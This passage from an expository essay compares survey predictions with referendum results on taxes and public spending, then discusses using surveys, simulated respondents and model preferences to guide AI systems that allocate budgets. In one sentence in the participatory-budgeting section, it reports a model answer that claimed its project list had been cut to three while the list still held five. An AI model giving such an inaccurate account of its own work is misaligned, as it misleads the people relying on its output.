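| Survey, those who thought it would have none | 25.6% |
| Actual referendum | 53.5% |

The survey was 3 points too low for the town as a whole and about 9 to 11 points too low in three of the six precincts. Vossler and Watson found that the precinct errors largely disappeared when they left out people who thought the survey would have no influence, which they see as support for the theory. But leaving those people out did not improve the figure for the whole town, which became 4 points too high. Someone who thinks officials ignore surveys may also distrust them with tax money, in which case a "no" was probably sincere, but nobody can check this because the ballot was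 secret.

Several things probably explain why these surveys did better than many experiments. Respondents faced the same choice in the survey as at the polls, a yes or no to one local project at a stated price, and everyone would have to pay if it passed. They also knew the river or the water supply and could judge what it was worth to them. The belief that the survey might matter can't be the whole explanation, because the Corvallis survey had no financial consequences and still matched the vote, although its respondents were about to make the same decision for real.

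None of the three studies included a cost-free question, so they can't show directly that stating the cost improved the prediction. They do show that people's answers to a trade-off question can come close to their actual behavior, at least when the proposal is specific and local.

Whether a survey matches a vote can also depend on how researchers count undecided respondents. In a separate study of a Corvallis vote on open space, *Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003), Vossler, Kerkvliet and two colleagues found that the survey matched the result only if they counted undecided respondents as opponents. According to a note on a 1998 survey by the City of Eugene, also in Oregon, voters undecided about money measures are much more likely to vote no than yes. In the riverfront study, however, the match did not depend on counting them as opponents. A pollster can't know in advance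 which rule will apply, and if 15% of respondents are undecided, the choice of rule can determine whether a measure appears to be winning.

### Washington's carbon taxes

Washington State held the first American votes on a carbon tax, and polls there were far off. A few months before the second vote, Naked Capitalism (2018) reported that almost 70% of the state's voters would support a measure to regulate carbon pollution. That November, 43.4% voted for one.

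That poll question is a weak comparison because it was cost-free and "regulate" could mean many things. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019) made a much better comparison in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* The two measures they studied both started at $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide but used the money differently.

| | 2016 measure | 2018 measure |
|---|---|---|
| Main use of the money | Cutting the sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, help for low-income workers | Clean energy and other environmental projects |
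| Spending by supporters | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending by opponents | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Share voting yes | 40.8% | 43.4% |

Just before the results of the 2018 vote came in, Anderson and colleagues showed the text of that year's measure to people across the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 3,760 who answered, 77% said they would vote for it. Weighting the sample to match voters' party and background lowered the figure to 67%.

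The text mentioned "pollution fees" and what the money would pay for, but no amount and no effect on household bills, so it described the cost in very mild terms. The wording can't explain the 24-point gap between the survey and the result, because Washington's voters were judging the same measure. The state's politics can't explain it either, because Washington is more liberal than the country as a whole.

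Part of the gap seems to come from the campaign. Washington respondents were about 20 points less likely to support the measure than people elsewhere with similar politics and backgrounds. On 11 other environmental issues, such as drilling in the Arctic, they were between 5 points less and 8 points more likely to take the liberal side, so they were not generally less green. But unlike other Americans, they had just lived through two campaigns about carbon taxes.

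The estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the comparison can't show which part of the campaign mattered. Opponents told voters that the "fee" was a $2.3 billion energy tax. They spent twice as much as supporters in 2018, and people may also become more cautious when a vote is real. Money alone doesn't explain the defeats, since supporters outspent opponents by two to one in 2016 and did slightly worse than in 2018. In 2016, however, several environmental groups refused to back the measure because they wanted the revenue to pay for green projects.

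Another part of the gap comes from the sample, and a better question would not have corrected it. The survey overstated the actual vote even among respondents in Washington, who had seen the campaign. The same weighting produced accurate figures for House of Representatives elections, so the people who answered must have been more supportive of carbon taxes than other voters of the same party, age and education.

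Anderson and colleagues also used results from about 6,000 precincts to study why people voted no. Ideology, which they measured by votes on 12 other ballot measures such as gun control and the minimum wage, explained 91% of the differences between precincts. The tax would have cost people about the same everywhere, $266 per person a year on average, so the cost could have lowered support in every precinct without creating differences between them. They estimated that the cost was enough to turn the average precinct against the tax. In the version published in 2023, they wrote more cautiously that higher energy costs partly explain the average voter's opposition.

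Voters gave little weight to what they would get back. The 2016 measure would have cut everyone's sales tax, yet the average voter did not seem to expect the cut to make up for higher energy prices. KFF's respondents reacted similarly to a health plan that would raise their taxes but lower their overall costs.

A poll with a price attached would not have predicted the result either. The cost of $266 a year is about $22 a month, and in AP-NORC's 2018 national poll only about a quarter of Americans accepted a climate fee of roughly that size. Washington's voters were much more favourable, perhaps because they are more liberal and because their measure said how the state would spend the money. The cost-free poll overestimated support by about 25 points, and the priced one probably underestimated it by 15 to 20. In the three towns, by contrast, the survey described the same proposal that people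 later voted on, including its price.

### Ballots that state the tax

Washington's ballot did not include the amount voters would pay. Colorado's constitution has required since 1992 that any ballot question about a tax increase open with the amount. In November 2016, Colorado voted on a state health plan that would have covered every resident and replaced most private insurance. A 10% payroll tax, two thirds of it paid by employers, would have provided much of the money. The ballot question opened with the proposed increase in state taxes, $25 billion a year.

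In Colorado, 21% voted for the health plan. Six months earlier, Gallup had found that 58% of Americans favoured replacing the Affordable Care Act with a federally funded programme for everyone. Hillary Clinton won 48% of the Colorado vote on the same day, so fewer than half of her voters can have supported the plan. Its support was also lower than the 37% that Medicare for All received in KFF's 2019 poll after the question mentioned taxes.

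The sum on the ballot was about $4,500 per resident, and it did not subtract the premiums that people would no longer pay. Voters therefore saw the cost much as survey respondents do when they hear about a tax but not the savings. No one can say how many votes the plan lost as a result. The state's Democratic governor and abortion rights groups opposed it. The groups feared that women would lose coverage because the state constitution banned public funding of abortion. Many people who wanted a national plan may also have doubted that one state could run its own. A poll about the general idea could not have captured any of these objections.

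Since 2019, Texas has required every school bond ballot to include a blunter statement, "This is a property tax increase". A school bond lets a district borrow money for buildings and repay it from property taxes. The statement appears even if the tax rate will stay the same because the district is paying off older debts. It is then accurate in the sense that taxes would otherwise fall, but many voters will take it to mean that their bills will go up.

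Comparing approval rates before and after 2019 does not isolate the effect of the sentence about taxes, because Texas changed other rules at the same time. Districts now have to put large stadiums and swimming pools into separate propositions, so voters can reject them without also rejecting new classrooms. More propositions could therefore fail even if no voter paid any attention to the sentence. The pandemic and higher interest rates, which followed soon after, could also have affected approval rates. A clean test would need some randomly chosen districts to leave out the sentence, which the law does not allow.

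California shows how unreliable a simple comparison would be. Since 2018, local measures there that raise taxes or issue bonds have had to list the amount raised each year, the rate and the duration. Most local school bonds still passed in November 2018, but fewer than half passed in March 2020, and most passed again that November. The rule was the same at all three elections, so something else caused the swings, such as who turned out or how worried people were about the economy.

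The California rule also affects how much voters learn about the benefits. The ballot description is limited to 75 words, so each word about the tax leaves less room to describe what it would pay for. As a result, a ballot question that states the cost can unintentionally become one-sided.

### What a vote can't show

A vote is a better guide than a poll to what people will do, but it is an imperfect measure of what the public wants because voters are not a random sample of the public. Leininger and Heyne note in *How Representative Are Referendums?* that turnout is usually lower than in parliamentary elections and that richer and better-educated citizens are more likely to take part. In Washington, among precincts with similar politics and populations, turnout 10 points higher went with about 1 point less support for the carbon taxes. The Corvallis and Middleborough studies avoided this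 problem by including only people who had voted, so they do not test whether surveys describe non-voters correctly.

Campaigns can push voters as well as inform them. Anderson and colleagues cite research on Californian initiatives in which a proposal that starts with 51% support ends with 40% if opponents spend twice as much as supporters. This 11-point fall is about as large as the gap between some cost-free and trade-off questions. If opponents had less money, the same proposal might pass, and the public's preferences would appear to have changed. But many voters learn about a proposal's cost from the campaign, so removing its influence would not give a better measure of their preferences.

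Surveys can be inaccurate even when cost plays no part. Funk (2016), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, compared the results of 184 Swiss referendums between 1987 and 2007 with surveys that asked people afterwards how they had voted. Respondents had already heard the campaign and made a real choice, so hypothetical bias can't explain the errors. Some people must have misreported their vote, or those who answered must have differed from those who didn't. The errors were among the largest for immigration and international integration, where people may be unwilling to tell an interviewer what they think.

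The same reluctance may affect answers to questions about public spending. Refusing to help poor families sounds selfish when nobody has mentioned a cost, and a trade-off question gives people a respectable reason to say no. Some of the fall in support when a question names a tax could therefore come from people admitting a view they already held. A secret ballot removes this embarrassment, which may explain part of the gap between polls and votes regardless of cost.

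## Using survey answers to guide AI systems that allocate resources

An AI system that divides a city's repair budget, a charity's grants or a hospital's appointments makes many small choices that nobody votes on. Surveys are a cheap way for its designers to find out what people want. How useful the answers are depends on what information the system needs.

### Directions and exchange rates

Suppose someone values money spent on buses (x₁) and libraries (x₂) according to this formula:

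w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the person cares about each service, and the logarithm makes each extra unit of money worth a little less than the one before. More money for either service always raises the total, whatever the weights, so this person says yes to a cost-free question about spending more on buses and to one about spending more on libraries.

One more unit of money for buses adds about w₁/x₁ to the total, and one more for libraries adds about w₂/x₂. If these gains differ, moving money to the service with the larger gain raises the total, so the best split makes them equal. Since the budget is fixed at x₁ + x₂ = 100, buses should get 100 × w₁/(w₁ + w₂), which divides the money in proportion to the weights.

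| | Ana (weights 3 and 1) | Ben (weights 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| More for buses? | Yes | Yes |
| More for libraries? | Yes | Yes |
| Best budget (buses/libraries) | 75/25 | 25/75 |

A cost-free survey can't tell Ana and Ben apart, although they want opposite budgets. They differ in their exchange rate, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. Starting from an even split, Ana would give up library money for bus money at a rate of up to 3 to 1, and Ben at no more than 1 to 3. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) states the general rule that in the best allocation, the exchange rate between any two uses equals the ratio of what a little more of each would cost. Here a unit costs the same for either use, so the ratio is 1.

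If an AI system has only Ana's answer that she wants more of both, it might reasonably split the money equally. By her own formula, splitting 100 equally is worth as much to her as about 88 divided in the best way for her, so the equal split wastes about 12% of the money. If the system used Ben's preferences by mistake and split the 100 into 25/75, the result would be worth about 58 to her.

A single trade-off question is slightly more useful than a cost-free one. If Ana says she would cut libraries to pay for buses, the allocator learns which way to move from the current budget but not how far. To learn that, it would have to repeat the question at other starting points. If Ana would still move money from libraries to buses when buses get 70% of the combined budget, but not when they get 80%, her best budget lies between those two splits.

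Real people can have enough of a service, but the formula assumes they never do. The allocator also has to weigh Ana against Ben. Adding up their values gives an even split of a shared budget, which neither of them wants, and a different idea of fairness might give another answer. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) includes an explicit choice of this kind. In this benchmark, a language model hands out work to a community of smaller models, and its score is the return on investment multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. With this formula, the benchmark's designers set an exchange rate between efficiency and equality. If the Gini coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the return has to grow by a third to keep the score the same.

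### How public opinion reaches AI systems

The newest approach replaces some survey respondents with a language model. Researchers give the model a description of a person and have it answer questions as that person would. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) credits this method, known as silicon sampling, to a 2023 study that gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study.

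*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) uses simulated answers only alongside real ones, because simulated answers can be badly off. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of the population wants more spent on schools. It also predicts 75% for the 1,000 people in a real survey, but only 60% of them say so. The model is 15 points too high for the people surveyed, so the corrected estimate for the population is 70 − 15 = 55%. This estimate can be more precise than one from the survey alone, because the survey is needed only to measure the model's errors. If the predictions account for 10% of the variation in people's answers, the survey becomes as precise as one with 1/(1 − 0.10) = 1.11 times as many respondents.

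Wei and Zhu used model predictions, corrected with real people's answers, to estimate 83 measures from the General Social Survey and a national health survey. When estimating averages, conventional statistical models trained on survey data improved precision as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would, and language models helped less. The measures included the General Social Survey's spending items, which don't mention cost. The correction works only for the wording that real people answered, so it can improve an estimate of how many people want more spent on schools but can't show how many would still want it after hearing about the tax.

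Other lists of questions for simulated respondents are similar. One item on government help with health insurance in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) offers an increase, a decrease or no change in spending, without mentioning who pays. *SocioVerse* (2025), a project that simulates voters, has an item on providing more services "even if it means an increase in spending". This mentions a cost, though more vaguely than a tax reminder does.

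A second way to use survey answers is to compare a model's own answers with those of a population. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 questions from a German environmental survey to 31 models. The questions measure environmental concern and attitudes without mentioning costs. On both scales, 19 of the models scored higher than the average German. The researchers also asked the models what a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. Most answers fell between €50 and €200, well below the German Environment Agency's estimate of €300 for the damage a tonne causes. The paper compares these prices with official figures, not with the public's answers, so it doesn't show whether they are higher than the prices Germans would choose. But a model that expresses more environmental concern than the public when no cost is mentioned may still put a modest price on pollution.

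Such comparisons go back to 2023, when Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys by the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey. They measured how closely a model's answers resembled those of people in each country. Some World Values Survey questions include a trade-off, such as the one asking people to choose between the environment and economic growth. But the comparison measures only resemblance, so a model could match a country on every question without showing what people there would give up for anything.

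AI companies have also asked the public about the rules their models should follow. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. The company found that the rankings agreed with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, about 80% of the time. OpenAI's earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies of a similar size.

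The rankings make people choose between responses, but they don't have to give anything up to get the one they prefer. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". Someone might prefer a model that writes erotica without considering the safety of children. The company's internal reviewers weighed those tradeoffs afterwards, along with risks that the participants never saw, such as large-scale political manipulation. Some of the public's preferences led to changes in the document, and the reviewers set others aside.

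Anthropic had tried a more direct vote in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans voted for or against short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. Participants could agree with as many statements as they liked, including ones that would sometimes conflict, and the vote did not specify any downside to following them.

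Participatory budgeting is the exception, because every project has a price and the total is fixed. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared 180 simulated voters with 180 students who voted on how to spend CHF 60,000 on projects in Zurich. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) used models to predict how many votes proposals would win in Toulouse, Warsaw and Wrocław. In one version, the models were shown the costs and vote counts from the previous election.

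In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) had language models choose which projects to fund in 24 ballots, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. They compared the results with those of a simple algorithm that funds the projects with the most approvals per dollar until the money runs out. On average, the models' choices satisfied 67% as many approvals as the algorithm's. The figure was 68% when the models got only each voter's age, sex and education instead of the votes.

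That second result could mean that models are good at predicting what people want, or that a list of cheap projects does fairly well whoever is voting. The difference matters because a city that skipped the vote because of the 68% result would be funding the model's guesses. Between 20% and 28% of the models' answers also broke the rules on format or spending. One answer included a note that its five projects cost $815,825, which was over budget, and that the list had been cut to three, but the final list still had all five. These were open models from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

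### When a price appears

Simulated respondents would be much more useful to an allocator if their support fell with price, as people's does. Alexander and Kling (2026) ran the clearest test so far in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. They gave six language models a survey about improving rivers and lakes in the central United States, in which people had voted on plans that came with a yearly household tax. Each model advised a household with a stated income whether to vote yes, instead of imitating a respondent. The taxes ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years.

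For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 advised voting yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000, or 4% of income. At that tax, GPT-4o mini still advised voting yes 87% of the time. The two newest models in the study were more sensitive to the size of the tax. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never advised voting yes, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time.

The flat responses may come partly from the format. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling have not yet tried the reverse order. When they asked for the most a household should pay, instead of a yes or no, Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. In the yes-or-no format, it had answered "Yes" to taxes far above those amounts.

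Newer models got the direction right but not the amount. The table shows estimates of what a household would pay each year to improve water quality by one level on a six-level scale.

| Source of the estimate | Rivers and lakes near home | An area elsewhere | Near home ÷ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $316 | $165 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | 1.8 |

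An allocator that must divide a fixed sum for water between places needs the ratios in the last column, where the models came reasonably close to people in most cases. An exception was Terra's ratio for a larger improvement, which was 3.9, compared with 2.2 for people. The dollar amounts matter when water competes with schools or roads. An allocator that used the models' amounts would give water far too much, unless the models exaggerated everything else by the same factor.

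In consumer research, AI models often underestimate what people would pay for product features. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* cites a laptop study in which an older model put the value of memory and storage at 64% to 90% of what people would pay. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), estimates from models without special training are often inaccurate or even have the wrong sign, as if people would pay to avoid a feature they want. Training a model on real choices in the same product category corrected the sign.

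Detailed knowledge of individuals helps to some extent. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans on about 500 questions and built a "digital twin" of each, a language model given most of that person's answers. The twins' average demand for 40 products fell as the price rose, as people's did, except that it did not fit this pattern when the product was free. The twins did worst at a price of zero, the shopping equivalent of a cost-free question.

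Across 17 tasks, the twins matched their originals with 72% accuracy. People who repeated the tasks two weeks later matched their own earlier answers with 82% accuracy, and random guessing would have scored 59%. The twins were therefore a little more than halfway from guessing to a person's own consistency. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the best model correctly predicted people's heating choices in an energy survey 77% of the time, which the researchers judged too low for practical use.

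None of these studies asked simulated respondents about the same policy with and without its cost and compared the drop in support with the drop among people. Experiments on other kinds of wording suggest that the two would not match well. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) tested whether twins react as people do when organ donation or green energy is the default instead of something they have to choose, and found that the estimates based on twins were substantially biased. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated published conjoint experiments with simulated respondents and concluded that getting the direction of most effects right is not enough for them to replace people.

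Simulated opinion also tends to be too partisan. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins of conservatives opposed price regulation more consistently than the conservatives themselves did. A simulation with this bias could easily miss how a tax reminder brought left and right closer together in Germany.

### What models say and what they choose

Even perfect survey data would not fully determine how an AI system allocates resources, because the system's own tendencies also affect its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that someone who delegates an allocation to a model can't specify in advance what they would want in every case. The model decides the remaining cases, and the study found that its choices shift with how the options are presented.

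Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models, comparing the principles they endorse in the abstract with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Other researchers have since summarised its result as a substantial gap. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the scenarios were hypothetical too, since a model told that it controls a runaway trolley has no reason to believe it. Such scenarios are therefore also open to hypothetical bias. In Wang and colleagues' study, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a dull task, such as alphabetising a list, more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and more capable models showed this tendency more strongly.

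A test in medical diagnosis comes closer to allocation. If a doctor considers missing an illness nine times worse than raising a false alarm, the doctor should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 10%, the point at which the expected harms of the two errors are equal. This 9-to-1 ratio is an exchange rate between the errors. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models what exchange rates they would use in diagnosing conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, then worked out which rates best explained the models' actual decisions.

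| Model | Decisions consistent with the rates it stated | Decisions consistent with the rates inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The right-hand column has an advantage, because the researchers estimated those rates from the same decisions the rates were used to explain. But the left-hand figures are low even without that comparison, so asking these models how they weigh one harm against another would have been a poor way to find out. When Yamin and colleagues put the desired rates in the prompt, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little or too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. A council that gave such a system its residents' exchange rates would still have to check that the system was using them.

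Some of the gap between statements and choices comes from how the questions are asked. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to decide moral dilemmas where such values conflict. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, their remaining answers predicted their decisions much better. For one large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they could also say "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero. Pollsters face the same difficulty with people who have no settled view, and a system that allocates resources can't use "depends" as an answer.

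A model can also rank outcomes consistently without having a stable exchange rate between them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking for each of seven models predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Mikaelson and Shiller (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied the stakes in trade-offs that affected the models themselves, such as restrictions on their abilities. They detected no trade-off in 26 of 48 combinations of model and scenario, and a coherent pattern in only five. The studies differ in models and subjects, but the contrast resembles the difference between a voter's position on an issue and the priority the voter gives it.

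Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models' dollar estimates of people's preferences are consistent. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, it should also estimate that the traveller would be indifferent between them when the first costs $50 more. They asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. For every model, no single set of values fitted all its answers. The best fit was off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of the direct comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question pointed to opposite choices. People are inconsistent too, and the study did not measure whether they are more so. But if a system infers what residents want by questioning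 a model, the wording of the query can change the budget.

### Three ways to use the answers

An allocator could ignore cost-free answers and use only trade-off answers, since only trade-off questions can distinguish Ana from Ben. But the trade-off is usually against money, and what people will pay depends on what they have. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equally dirty air, and the richer one would pay $400 per household to clean it while the poorer one would pay $100. An allocator that follows willingness to pay would clean the richer neighbourhood's air first. Using a model to estimate willingness to pay could make this worse. Sonnet 5 and Terra increased their estimates of what people would pay for clean water at least in proportion to income, and sometimes about twice as steeply. In studies of people, the link is usually much weaker.

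Trade-off questions don't have to use dollars. Knapsack and quadratic voting give everyone the same budget, which removes the advantage of wealth. But equal budgets don't account for differences in need. For example, a neighbourhood with more sick children may need cleaner air more than others do.

Others would use cost-free answers to set goals and limits, and leave the trade-offs to elected bodies. Such answers show the direction of public preferences fairly well (Americans plainly want more spent on education than on foreign aid), and a legislature can see the whole budget. OpenAI's exercise divided the work similarly, except that the company's own staff weighed the trade-offs. However, a legislature can't weigh every trade-off in advance. It can give a clinic $2 million, but it will not decide which of two patients gets the last appointment on Tuesday. If it sets no rule for such cases,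 the outcome will depend on the software's defaults.

A council could address this by voting on the weights, publishing them and sending cases the weights don't cover to an official. Voters can remove a council whose weights they dislike, but they can't remove a pollster. Limits need the same caution as goals, however, because people who agree that nobody should wait more than four hours in an emergency department have not said what other care they would give up to guarantee it.

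A third view is that neither kind of answer should be trusted, because both depend on who writes the question, as KFF's polls on Medicare for All showed. The company or ministry that runs the allocation system may also commission the survey, and it could easily word the questions in a one-sided way that is hard to notice.

But refusing to use surveys doesn't remove the need for weights. A programmer may choose them, or they may come from the model's habits without anyone choosing them. The models in Kunkel and colleagues' study had a price for carbon that no voter had approved, and some of their answers shifted towards the views of whoever was asking. Sceptics can reply that they would rather rely on findings that different researchers have reached. Support for taxing top earners, for example, appeared in Zacher's bundles, in the balanced packages of Bremer and Bürgisser and in ordinary polls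 about tax. An allocator could act on findings like that and treat the rest as unknown.

The second view is easiest to defend for large choices, such as how to divide money between schools and pensions, because legislatures already make those choices in public. It is less useful for choices within a single budget line, where an AI system is most likely to work. Trade-off answers are the better guide there, provided that the questions include what most surveys leave out.

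### What the questions would have to specify

A question for a system that divides a city's money between buses and libraries might read: "The city spends $12 million a year on buses and $8 million on libraries. Would you move $1 million from libraries to buses? Main routes would run every 10 minutes instead of every 12, and two of the nine libraries would close on Saturdays. Your taxes would not change." (The figures are invented.)

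This question gives the cost as an amount and states what that amount would buy. It also names the alternative, so respondents don't have to guess what would be cut. Finally, it makes clear who would bear the cost, so respondents should be able to tell that library users would lose out and taxpayers would pay nothing extra.

Larger policies are harder to describe. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) asked Americans about a climate package that would require higher income taxes and lower military spending. Participants set the tax rate they would support, starting from the current average of about 15%, and the share of the budget they would give the military, starting from 16%. These questions are far better than asking whether people support climate action, because they specify who would pay and what would be cut, and they let people say how much. But neither question gave the package's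 total cost, so someone who chose a 17% tax rate could not know whether that was enough.

Measuring strength of preference takes more than one question. The city could offer the same swap at several starting points, as with Ana, or ask people to divide points. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes an online experiment on participatory budgeting in Zurich in which participants divided 100 points between transport, culture and green space by how much they cared about each. Points are quick to collect and show how much people care about a subject, but they don't show how much one more bus is worth to them. Swaps do show this, but they make the survey longer.

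Finally, the answers have to be stable enough to act on. Individuals' answers to Groot and Pommer's budget game were not, but averages are more stable, at least for purchases. When Toubia and colleagues repeated their pricing questions after two weeks, the average demand curves were practically indistinguishable.

The city would need to ask some of the same people its questions again with the options in reverse order, and to ask a new sample whenever costs change or a major event happens. A system that used answers from early May 2020 to divide Austin's budget that June would have missed the shift in opinion on police funding. If the repeated answers put the best share for buses anywhere between 55% and 70%, the current 60% is within that range, so the survey gives the system no reason to move money.
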